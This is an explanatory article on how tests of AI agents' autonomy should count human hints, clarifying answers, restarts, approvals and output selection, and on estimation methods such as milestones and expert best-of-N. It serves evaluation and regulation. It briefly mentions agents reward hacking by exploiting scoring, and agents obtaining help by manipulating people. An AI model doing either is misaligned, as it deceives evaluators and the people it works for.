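# What Counts as Unassisted: Human Hints, Restarts and Interventions in Tests of AI Agents

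## Why a test of autonomy needs a rule about human help

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. A plain chatbot stops after answering a question, whereas an agent can open files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else until it has a result or runs out of time. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. They note that OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses a model directing its own process and use of tools. Both descriptions involve some sort of independence. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy, meaning the capacity to operate without external guidance, as one of five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent.

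Suppose an agent has to reproduce a published data analysis. It receives an economics paper, the survey data behind it and a computer with statistical software, and it has to write code that produces the paper's main table of results. One attempt, from the first instruction to the final output, is called a run. After the run, a human or automatic scorer compares the agent's numbers with the published ones.

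An autonomy test is a collection of such tasks, with a method for using the scores to judge what the agent can do on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an example protocol for such tests in 2024. The evaluator first improves the agent's prompts and software on practice tasks, then runs the agent on a separate set of tasks, scores each run and combines the scores. METR advises tracking statistical uncertainty and repeating runs where necessary, because an agent's success at the same task can vary a great deal between attempts.

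Suppose that the agent's table matches the published one, but people were involved in the run. Halfway through, the agent asked which year of the survey to use, and a researcher replied. Overnight, the server crashed and a technician restarted the agent. Someone also had to click "allow" before the agent could download a software package. Without a rule about human help, two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent reproduced the analysis by itself.

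### The proposals to restrict autonomous systems

Whether a system counts as autonomous would have legal consequences under several current proposals. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would prohibit full artificial general intelligence, which combines all three, and would make developers of such systems strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Developers of systems that lack one of the properties could claim a safe harbour, which would return them to ordinary fault-based liability. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, describes as AI that people can control and use, such as a narrow game-playing program or a knowledgeable system that only answers questions.

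One of the safe harbours is for "passive" AI, which Aguirre defines in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* as a system with very little ability, "even under modest modification", to perform complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement and control. To claim the safe harbour, a developer would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and an agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve it. The safety case would presumably have to include test results, along with a convention for how to count runs in which people took part.

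The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, uses the same three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) to sort AI systems into risk tiers. Under its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a regulator counts how many of the three a system has to a high degree. The institute placed OpenAI's o3 model in Tier 2 because it rated the model as highly general and intelligent. A finding of strong autonomy would by itself move such a system into Tier 3. A Tier 2 developer must register the training with a national authority and submit an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm. A Tier 3 developer needs approval of its safety plan before training, and then a formal mathematical verification that the system meets its specifications.

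The institute calls autonomy strong if a system can perform many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions "without significant human oversight or intervention". Aguirre's appendix uses nearly the same wording but also includes systems that people can easily make capable of this. Both texts list GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, but under Aguirre's broader definition, a developer who puts such a language model inside agent software may change its classification without changing the model itself. Neither text specifies when an intervention is significant. Aguirre says that companies, non-governmental organisations and government agencies should develop standards that define such terms.

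Others also want rules to depend on how autonomous a system is. The European think tank interface proposes classifying agents by autonomy as a first step towards legal categories and liability rules. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) demands independent oversight, and review before development begins, for highly autonomous systems whose controllability is not obvious. Some bills avoid the issue, such as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, which defines what it would ban by capabilities, without reference to supervision. But any rule that treats autonomous systems more strictly than tools needs a way to distinguish the two.

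### When people can take part

People take part in a test before, during and after the run. An intervention is any human act between the start of the run and its scoring that can change the run's course or result.

The task description is written before the agent starts, so it is not an intervention, but a detailed one can leave the agent much less to do. If it names the survey year, the variables and the respondents to exclude, the agent mostly has to program. An agent given only the paper and the words "reproduce the main table" must also work out those details, so its success without help shows more. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes its own tasks as self-contained and well-specified, and observes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a project. A test report therefore has to include the task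 description so that readers can judge how much an unassisted success shows.

METR's account also shows that tests take a lot of human work even when nobody coaches the agent. Before the main runs, staff choose the software that connects the model to its tools and adjust it to remove spurious failures, which come from easily fixed problems such as bugs or crashes rather than from limits of the agent's ability. METR then launches six runs of each task, around a thousand in all. In theory these take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff restart runs. Afterwards, several reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. They re-score runs where necessary. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

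Almost every serious test of an AI agent involves people in some way, so a usable rule for what counts as "unassisted" has to separate the kinds of involvement. Six kinds cover most of what happens in practice. The first five occur during a run and the sixth occurs after it.

| Kind of involvement | What the person does | In the data-analysis example | What a success then leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
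| Hint | Gives the agent information about how to solve the task | A researcher mentions that the economists weighted the responses by region | Whether the agent would have found the step itself |
| Clarifying answer | States what the task is, without stating how to solve it | The agent asks which survey year to use, and a researcher names it | Whether working that out was part of the task |
| Restart | Starts the agent again after it has stopped | A technician relaunches the agent after a server crash | Whether the agent resumed its attempt or got a second one |
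| Environment repair | Fixes the computers, network, files or task materials, but not the agent's work | A technician replaces a damaged data file | Whether a capable agent should have coped with the fault |
| Approval | Permits an action at an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person | Someone allows the download of a software package | Whether the person's judgment affected anything |
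| Selection among outputs | Chooses which finished result goes to the scorer | A researcher submits the most plausible of five tables | How often the agent succeeds when nobody chooses |

Selection is easy to overlook because nobody intervenes while the agent works, but its effect can be large. If an agent succeeds in 30 per cent of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A researcher who can recognise the right table can therefore make a weak agent look reliable without sending it any messages.

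### Help given and help needed

A log of interventions records help given, the human involvement in a run. A rule about autonomy is usually meant to measure help needed, the least human involvement with which the agent reaches a stated success rate. The two can differ greatly. For example, a hospital might require a statistician to approve every command that an agent runs on patient data. After a month the log would hold thousands of approvals, even though the agent might have produced exactly the same tables without the statistician.

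People also misjudge when an agent needs help. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users were wrong about when a human had to take over. A log of such users' sessions reflects both the agent's limits and the users' beliefs about those limits.

To measure how much help an agent needs, an evaluator has to vary the help it gets. Let S(h) be the share of runs that succeed when people give help up to level h. The help needed for a success rate p is then the lowest h at which S(h) is at least p. Suppose the agent doing the data analysis gets 20 runs at each level. It succeeds in 11 with no human contact, in 16 when a researcher answers questions about what the task is, and in 19 when the researcher also gives hints. The agent then appears to need no help for a required success rate of 50 per cent, clarifying answers for 80 per cent, and hints for 90 per cent.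 Whether it needs help therefore depends on the success rate required. The formula also assumes that the levels have a natural order, which is doubtful once restarts and approvals are included.

Twenty runs are also too few to tell whether the agent reaches the 50 per cent line unaided, because 11 successes are compatible with a true rate of roughly 34 to 74 per cent. Under METR's 2024 protocol, a developer in this situation who wants to show that a model is below a danger threshold must either repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval falls below the threshold, with a statistical correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above it.

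The help an agent receives in a test sets an upper limit on the help it needs. If the agent reaches the required success rate with only human approvals, it needs at most approvals. This assumes that help never does harm, which may not hold, since people sometimes give wrong answers confidently. Finding out whether the agent could succeed with less help requires testing it with less.

The proposals differ in which of the two they are about, and they don't always make this explicit. "Able to perform" and "even under modest modification" concern ability, and therefore the help needed. METR's protocol does too, since it targets systems that can accomplish harmful tasks "without humans being the bottleneck", including systems that obtain human assistance for themselves by hiring or manipulating people. On that view, an agent that pays a freelancer to find the missing survey file is still acting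 autonomously. By contrast, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), a position paper with three levels of autonomous AI, reserves the top level for systems that can develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight. Oversight depends on how an operator uses a system, and the operator can quickly end it without changing the system's abilities.

A bad rule can count an assisted result as autonomous, or count a capable agent as dependent because someone clicked a button. In the running example, suppose the agent's estimates are off until a researcher mentions the regional weighting. The agent applies it, the table matches, and the test report lists a success. Anyone who relies on that report will expect the agent to cope with the next paper, where no researcher is at hand. Now suppose the agent finds the weighting in a footnote, writes the code and checks the result, and a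 person who has read none of it clicks "allow" for a package download. A rule that counts every human act equally would record one intervention in each run and treat the two agents alike.

The second error is probably more dangerous for a regulator, because a developer can produce it on purpose. If a human click were enough for a system to count as passive, a company could add a confirmation button to a highly autonomous agent and claim the safe harbour. Aguirre's phrase about modest modification seems well suited to block this, since removing a button is a very modest change. The first error benefits companies that want to advertise what their agents can do.

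### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement in this area, but it does not settle the matter. It is a task length, measured by how long a human expert takes. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the point where that curve crosses 50 per cent, so an agent with a time horizon of two hours is predicted to have an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours.

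An agent's time horizon is not the length of time it can work unattended, though many readers interpret it that way. METR explicitly rejects this interpretation in its FAQ. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the two-hour task might take the agent well under an hour. An agent with a short horizon may also work for days. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Similarly, if the agent in the data-analysis example reproduced a thousand simple tables unattended over a weekend, its horizon would not change.

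The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

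In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The time a task takes a person indicates how difficult it is, but not how often someone has to step in while an agent does it. An evaluator can find that out only by recording what people did in each run and then testing how much of it the agent could have done without.

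## Hints: measuring how much of the solution a person supplied

Counting hints is a poor way to measure help, because one hint can be worth nothing or nearly the whole task. In the data-analysis example, the researcher's remark about regional weighting appears in the log as one hint whether or not the agent needed it. The remark changes nothing if the agent has just read the footnote on weighting, but it makes the difference between a wrong table and a right one if the agent would never have opened that footnote.

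In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) tested how much a one-page note helps an AI agent. They had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo over chat, with 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as possible. The workers built two. Ahmed and Khalil then used the transcripts to build a simulation of the first two shifts. Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per simulated trial without the note, and 9.2 with a note on where to buy parts and who could wire them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 improved only from 2.2 lamps to 4.6 with the same note. Each of Sol's averages comes from only five trials. Ahmed and Khalil had also revised the note in response to Sol's mistakes, so it may help Sol more than other agents. This problem is probably common, since people often write hints after watching a particular agent fail.

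Other hints reduce the work without changing the success rate. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), language models wrote heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a planning program's search. Some of the prompts included notes on the known difficulties of each type of problem. With Gemini 3 Flash, the notes did not change how many problems the program solved, but they reduced the amount of searching on about three quarters of the problems compared. The notes still count as assistance under the definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which covers any change in the task input that reduces the work needed to reach a target. An evaluator who gives agents unlimited time would see no benefit from such notes, but under a tight time limit they might determine whether an agent passes.

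A hint can also lower an agent's score. *InnovatorBench* (2025) gave agents AI research tasks with and without the reference solution. The solution raised scores on tasks that otherwise required inventing a method, such as designing a reward for training. It lowered scores on building, filtering and augmenting datasets, apparently because the agents tried to copy it exactly and could not code it correctly.

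### Running the same task at several levels of help

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the April 2025 safety report on the two models, describes a test that varied how much help the models received. The models had to get through two simulated computer networks to reach protected information. OpenAI ran each network in three configurations. In the first, the model received only the goal and a login key. In the second, it also received a rough plan. In the third, it received partial code for the solution.

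No model completed either network with the goal alone or with the plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini completed both with fairly high accuracy. OpenAI scored the first two configurations more generously, by whether at least one of twelve attempts succeeded, and the third by single attempts, so equal scoring would have made the contrast even sharper. Because neither model could solve the networks without the code, OpenAI concluded that they did not pose a high risk of autonomous cyber operations, in effect judging them by how much help they needed.

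The plan did help both models a little, since they completed more intermediate steps on the larger network with it, which a pass/fail score would not have shown. Some of OpenAI's earlier models failed on that network even with the code, partly because they did not always read it properly. A stronger agent can therefore gain more from a hint than a weaker one, so a large gain does not by itself show that an agent depends on hints.

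*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) provides help in the form of questions. Its 40 tasks come from hacking competitions in which players recover a secret string called the flag. In the guided mode, the agent answers a series of questions ending with "What is the flag?" The questions themselves reveal information. For instance, asking which file contains the account credentials tells the agent that some file does. Because the last question is the same as the original task, scores from the guided and unguided modes are comparable.

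With guidance, four of the eight models solved more tasks, one solved the same number and three solved fewer. GPT-4o went from 5 solved tasks to 7 and Llama 3.1 405B from 3 to 6, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 7 to 6. Each model had a single attempt per task, so a change of one task may be chance. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided one had 5 steps per question, and so more steps in total on any task with more than three questions. Some of the apparent effect of guidance could come from these extra steps.

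These models date from 2024, but evaluators still use the tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost comparison of security agents, ran a 39-task version. Some newer tests give the model little or no help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one that gives the model a verifiable objective on a real system but no information about where to look or how to proceed.

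Outside security, *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested GPT-4o on hard simulated office tasks and found that adding tiers of human hints about strategy raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.83. Feedback on the agent's earlier attempt had raised its score on hard tasks by only 0.04. So the agent could do much of the work once someone told it how to approach the problem, but it was bad at finding the approach itself, which an unaided score alone would not have shown.

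More help does not always improve an agent's performance. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce known improvements to the training of a small language model, with hints in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program in plain steps), a text description or a short paper. Pseudocode was the best single hint, and agents did best overall with all three. But adding one of the other hints to the pseudocode could make OpenAI's o3-mini substantially worse, while it helped the R1 model. If more help can lower the success rate, an evaluator who tests only the most generous level and sees the agent fail cannot conclude that it would fail with less help, and so has to test every level.

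The levels also need definitions, because two people giving "a rough plan" may reveal very different amounts of the solution. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) sets in advance what each level may reveal. A separate model writes hints about a faulty program. For a level 2 hint, it may describe which inputs fail and how the output is wrong, but it does not see which part of the code is suspect. A level 4 hint may point to the suspect code but may not suggest a repair. A check rejects any hint that reveals something reserved for a higher level, and the model tries again.

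*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), which studied hints that disclose names from a reference program, recommends judging hints by what they disclose as well as by how much they raise scores. This seems especially important for a legal test, because a hint's content stays the same even though the gain from it changes with every new model, and a regulator can read the content without running anything.

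### Starting the agent partway through

Hint levels are of little use when an agent almost never succeeds. For a dangerous task, it may matter whether the unaided success rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and at the lower rate an evaluator would need about 100,000 runs to see one success. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two methods for estimating such low rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) restated both in simpler form and tested them.

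The first is the milestone method. The evaluator divides the task into stages, starts the agent at the beginning of each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it gets through. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the stage rates:

P(task) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage n, given stage n − 1)

Suppose the data analysis has two stages, cleaning the survey data and producing the table, and the agent gets through each 5 per cent of the time, so it completes the whole task in 0.25 per cent of runs. There is a more than three in four chance that a hundred runs of the whole task would contain no successes. A hundred runs of each stage would typically contain about five successes per stage, and multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate for the whole task with roughly a tenth of the variance.

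The prepared starting point is itself a large hint, since it gives the agent the finished earlier stages. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution, while Højmark and colleagues mostly used the agent's own successful attempts. This choice can change the milestone estimate a lot. On one two-stage task, the agent passed both stages in 1 per cent of complete runs. The milestone estimate was 0.1 per cent when the second stage started from the agent's own first-stage work, which was poor, and 4.3 per cent when it started from a human's.

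Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone estimates with the agents' actual success rates on ten tasks. The agents used GPT-4o on most tasks and GPT-3.5 on the rest. The researchers ran each full task 100 times and each stage 100 times. When they required every intermediate answer to be right and in the right order, the true rate fell outside the 97.5 per cent confidence interval on only one task. When they checked only the final answer, as a user or a regulator normally would, the true rate was above the interval on seven of the ten.

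The method underestimates success because agents often reach the goal by a route that skips a milestone. In one task, the agent had to follow a trail of puzzles through a set of folders. It gave the right final answer in 79 of 100 runs but passed all the milestones in 46, and the milestone estimate of its success rate was 39 per cent. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which ought to favour the method. Ordinary work, such as fixing several bugs in a large program, may have no required order, so the error is likely to be larger.

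*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to repeated attempts. It reanalyses one of Phuong and colleagues' results, a four-stage task on which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every stage. It calculates how many tries, each being one attempt at one stage, an agent could have before that record no longer supported a limit of 1 per cent on its chance of completing the task, at 97.5 per cent confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each stage it has passed. Someone who saves the agent's progress could therefore raise its chance of completing the task considerably without telling it anything. The calculation assumes that there is no other route to the goal, so it shares the weakness that Højmark and colleagues found.

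### Measuring an expert's help in bits

Phuong and colleagues' second method, expert best-of-N, is for stages that the agent never gets through. An expert steers the agent and the evaluator measures how much steering it took. As Højmark and colleagues restate it, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Each time the agent is due to act, the evaluator samples N possible next actions from the model instead of one.
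2. The evaluator sorts them by the probability that the model gives to each, with the likeliest first.
3. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. The agent takes that action.
4. If the chosen action was at rank i, the evaluator records log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.
5. At the end of a successful run, the evaluator adds up the bits and takes 2^(−total bits) as the estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding alone.

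Steps 4 and 5 together amount to multiplying 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the choices in the run.

The formula for counting bits comes from information theory, where singling out an item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The method assumes that the useful action is at rank i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2 for the first rank, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an infinite list these probabilities add up to 1, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and successive terms cancel. Singling out the first-ranked action therefore takes 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the sixteenth about 8.1. If the probability instead halved at each rank, starting from 1/2, the sixteenth would take 16 bits.

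Suppose the agent makes four decisions in the data analysis, and the expert picks the actions ranked 1, 3, 1 and 2. These choices supply 1, 3.6, 1 and 2.6 bits, or about 8.2 in total. The agent's estimated chance of succeeding unaided is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 288.

The expert here can correct the agent's course at every step, unlike a person who picks among finished outputs. Researchers can therefore study agents that would otherwise always fail, and the method doesn't require a fixed sequence of stages. But it is laborious, because an expert has to read several candidate actions for every step of every run.

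The method does not separate the expert's skill from their knowledge of what is wanted. If the task description leaves out the survey year and the expert picks an action that uses the right one, the number of bits goes up, although a more skilled agent could not have known which year was wanted. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical model of AI-assisted work, uses bits to measure just the information needed to specify what the person wants.

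### Why the bits did not predict success

Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the same ten tasks, with 16 candidate actions at each step. The estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. One task was to debug a script and use its output in a mathematical problem. The agent passed every stage in 30 of 100 unaided runs, but the estimate from the expert's bits was 5 per cent. On a task about analysing food sales, the agent gave the right final answer in 95 per cent of runs, but the estimate was 5.5 per cent. The individual estimates are rough because there were only three expert-guided runs per task, but small samples alone are unlikely to produce errors this large and all in the same direction.

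The main fault is that every step counts as at least 1 bit, however easy it is. In the simplest of the ten tasks, the agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and so on, through eight milestones. It succeeded in 96 per cent of runs, but eight first-ranked choices add up to 8 bits, which gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 256, or about 0.4 per cent, the figure Højmark and colleagues report.

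They explain the fault by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard technique that makes a rare event happen more often and then weights the results to correct for the change. The correct weight for an action is its probability under the agent alone, divided by its probability when the expert chooses. If almost any action would make progress, the weight should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never gives a weight above 1/2.

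A counterexample shows that no formula for converting bits into success rates can fix this. Suppose an easy task has three steps, and the expert picks the first-ranked action each time, for a total of 3 bits. A hard task also has three steps, but the first useful action at one of them is ranked 15th, so the total is about 9.9 bits. Now add seven trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug. Each adds 1 bit, bringing the total to 10. Both tasks now have an estimated success rate of about 0.1 per cent, although the agent still nearly always completes the easy one. Any formula that uses only the total number of bits would give the two tasks practically the same success rate. Højmark and colleagues think that a different prior would help only slightly.

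The problem gets worse as runs get longer. An agent that takes 200 actions, each the first on the list, accumulates 200 bits, so its estimated chance of success is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ even if it never needed the expert. An agent that writes a whole program in one action would get a much higher estimate than one that writes the same program line by line. In both cases a capable agent looks dependent on human help, which is the more dangerous error for a regulator.

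### Attempts to repair the measure

The same researchers tried a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. The evaluator again samples several next actions, but the expert now counts how many would make progress and then picks the best one to continue from. The share of useful actions is the step's success rate, and the evaluator combines the steps into an estimate for the task, as with milestones. If 14 of 16 actions are useful, the step has a success rate of 0.875, or about 0.2 bits of help. A step at which every action is useful adds practically no bits of help, so adding trivial steps no longer lowers the estimate.

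On the debugging task, the Expert Completion Ratio was 0.298, almost equal to the true rate of 0.300. However, that true rate counts only runs in which the agent passed every stage, and the share of runs with the right final answer was 0.400. The table below gives both rates and the three estimates for five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Right final answer | Every stage passed | Milestone estimate | Expert-bits estimate | Expert Completion Ratio |
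|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a simple program twice | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Debugging a script | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.050 | 0.298 |
| Following puzzles through folders | 0.790 | 0.460 | 0.392 | 0.004 | 0.367 |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 0.910 | 0.580 | 0.556 | 0.002 | 0.239 |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.004 | 0.984 |

The new measure is clearly better than the old one, but the debugging task makes it look better than it is. On the freon task, the agent was right 91 per cent of the time, but the ratio was 24 per cent. The ratio was below the share of right final answers on eight of the ten tasks. The measure also depends on the expert recognising every useful action, including those that begin a route the expert would not have taken. And since the run always continues from the best action, the later steps may be easier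 than those the agent would face alone, which pushes the estimate up. Højmark and colleagues recommend drawing on the established statistics of rare events instead.

The later measure closest to the bits measure is in *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026). Qin and Zhang measure how many bits of extra information a system needs to reproduce a known target, or something equivalent to it, with better systems needing fewer. They value a component, such as a search tool, by comparing the number of bits needed with and without it. The measure can detect an improvement while the success rate is still near zero, which was also the aim of expert best-of-N. When components interact, the value of each depends on what the system already has, just as the remark about regional weighting helps an agent less if it has already found the footnote.

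An evaluator could in principle measure the value of a human hint in the same way, but Qin and Zhang did not try this, and their five experiments are small and controlled, with settings such as reversed text and chess moves. For now, graded hint conditions give a regulator more reliable evidence. A finding that an agent succeeds with a certain plan and fails without it is less precise than a number of bits, but anyone with access to the agent, the task and the text of the plan can check it.

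## Clarifying answers: completing the task description or solving the task

When the researcher tells the agent which survey year to use, the reply completes the task description if nothing in the agent's materials gives the year. If the paper names the year in its data section and the agent has not read that far, the same reply does part of the agent's work. An evaluator therefore can't classify a reply by its wording alone. Three questions settle most cases:

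- Would every competent worker who asked get the same answer?
- Could the answer have been in the instructions without doing part of the work that the test is about?
- Would the answer be the same whatever the agent had done so far?

If all three answers are yes, the reply only completes the task description, and the evaluator can permit it. Otherwise it is a hint or some other form of help.

If a clarifying answer must be the same for everyone, it can't be advice. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed some details from 300 programming and database tasks or made them vague, and let agents ask for them. Every missing detail had to have one exact answer, such as a particular separator to put between two fields. "An appropriate separator" would not qualify, because it leaves the choice to whoever interprets it.

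Almost any hint could have been in the instructions, so the condition that a hint must not do part of the work matters most. A practical check is whether the agent could find the answer in its own materials. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill from the code, the database or the problem statement. They also rejected gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times.

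Leaving out this check can inflate results. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 bug reports and let agents question a language model that had the full reports. The model also had the names of the files that needed changing, which the agents could have worked out from the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60 per cent of the bugs for which it obtained the file names and 38 per cent of the others. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 67 and 61 per cent. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of bugs may differ in difficulty. Still, answers like these probably make weaker agents look more capable than they are.

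Clarification differs from correction in that it doesn't judge the agent's earlier work. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents working with people, classifies messages by their function and timing. Supplying a missing fact is clarification, while judging something the agent has produced is feedback. Even a one-word judgment can give away a lot, because an agent that may ask "is this right?" as often as it likes can try one method after another until the researcher says yes.

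A question asked late in a run can still be permissible, since many gaps in the task description only become visible during the work. Trinh and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but not look at the database, its questions covered 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could do both.

The table shows how the test applies to four questions from the data-analysis example, assuming that the evaluator has blanked out the published results in the agent's copy of the paper and that the paper does not give the survey year.

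| The agent's question | Same answer for everyone? | Could be in the instructions without doing the work? | Independent of the agent's progress? | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which survey year should I use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What should I do with people who skipped the income question? | Yes, if the economists made one definite choice | Only if the paper is silent and there is no usual default | Yes | Depends on the paper |
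| Did the economists weight the responses by region? | Yes | No, because a footnote says so | Yes | No |
| I have 4,212 respondents left. Is that right? | No | No | No | No |

Applying the test still requires judgment, as the question about income shows. An evaluator who wants to measure programming would put the economists' choice in the instructions, while one who wants to measure statistical judgment would leave it out and accept any defensible choice. The evaluator has to decide which to measure before the first run, because afterwards it is tempting to call a decisive reply a clarification. Refusals to answer also need neutral wording, because an evaluator who replies "Look in the paper" reveals that the paper contains something the agent has missed.

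### Why banning all answers distorts a test

An evaluator could avoid these judgments by refusing to answer any questions, but this can make a capable agent look incapable when the instructions are incomplete. Trinh and colleagues chose their tasks so that agents almost never succeeded without asking. The models they tested solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three runs when given all the missing details. The same models would have scored close to zero if they had not been allowed to ask questions.

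Banning clarifying answers can also make an agent look better than it is, because the agent may solve an easier problem than the intended one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's own checking left 212 candidate answers, of which mathematicians could clearly grade 200. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 correctly answered a misread version of the problem, often a trivial one. The success rate among the graded answers is therefore 31.5 per cent if valid answers to the wrong question count, and 6.5 per cent if they don't.

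Clarifying answers could have changed at most those 50 results, leaving aside any misreadings among the flawed answers. They would not have repaired a broken proof or produced an answer to the 488 problems for which Aletheia offered none. Not all 50 would have become successes, because the intended problems were usually harder than the misread ones. Among the other 150 graded answers, 13 were right, or about 9 per cent. At that rate, clarification would have added about four successes. Across all the problems that Aletheia attempted, the rate is closer to 2 per cent, which would add only one. Both estimates are crude, but they suggest that clarification would mostly have replaced correct answers to misread problems with failures on the intended ones.

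Aletheia would also have had to notice that it needed to ask. Feng and colleagues observe that it tends to pick the easiest reading of an ambiguous question, even when an expert would immediately see that nobody intended it. On another set of research problems, one run solved a problem that a second run, using a different underlying model, misread. So some misreadings reflect a weakness of the agent as well as loose wording. Rewriting a statement in advance to exclude the trivial reading would pass the test for a permissible answer, but telling the agent "that isn't what Erdős meant" after reading its proof would not.

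### Answer sheets, simulated users and people on standby

If an evaluator lets agents ask clarifying questions, every agent must be able to get the same answers. The strictest method is a fixed answer sheet. In HiL-Bench, a language model compares each question with a list of registered gaps. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Anyone can inspect the list, and an answer cannot contain more than its author wrote.

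The matching can still fail. In a check against human labels, the matching model recognised 91 per cent of the valid questions. It also rejects questions that it classifies as too broad, and answers at most one gap per question even if the agent asks about two. An agent can therefore fail because of how it phrased a reasonable question. A sheet also has no answer for a gap that was overlooked when it was written, and preparing one takes work. Trinh and colleagues put every task through five or six rounds of human review.

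Many benchmarks instead use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and has private information about what that person wants. It can handle unexpected phrasing, but it may reveal too much. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent across seven simulated customers. In 24.4 per cent of the successful runs, the simulated customer had broken its instructions.

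The most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when a customer opened the conversation with a name and telephone number. This barely changed the agent's success rate, so an evaluator could not detect the breach from the scores. But when the agent succeeded with such customers, it made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions.

A leak does more damage when the simulated user has access to the solution. If the model that plays the researcher has the economists' code, it might reveal the regional weighting when asked only about the survey year. The safest precaution is to give the simulator only information it may disclose. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, goes further and restricts the simulator to predefined replies when an agent asks for more information.

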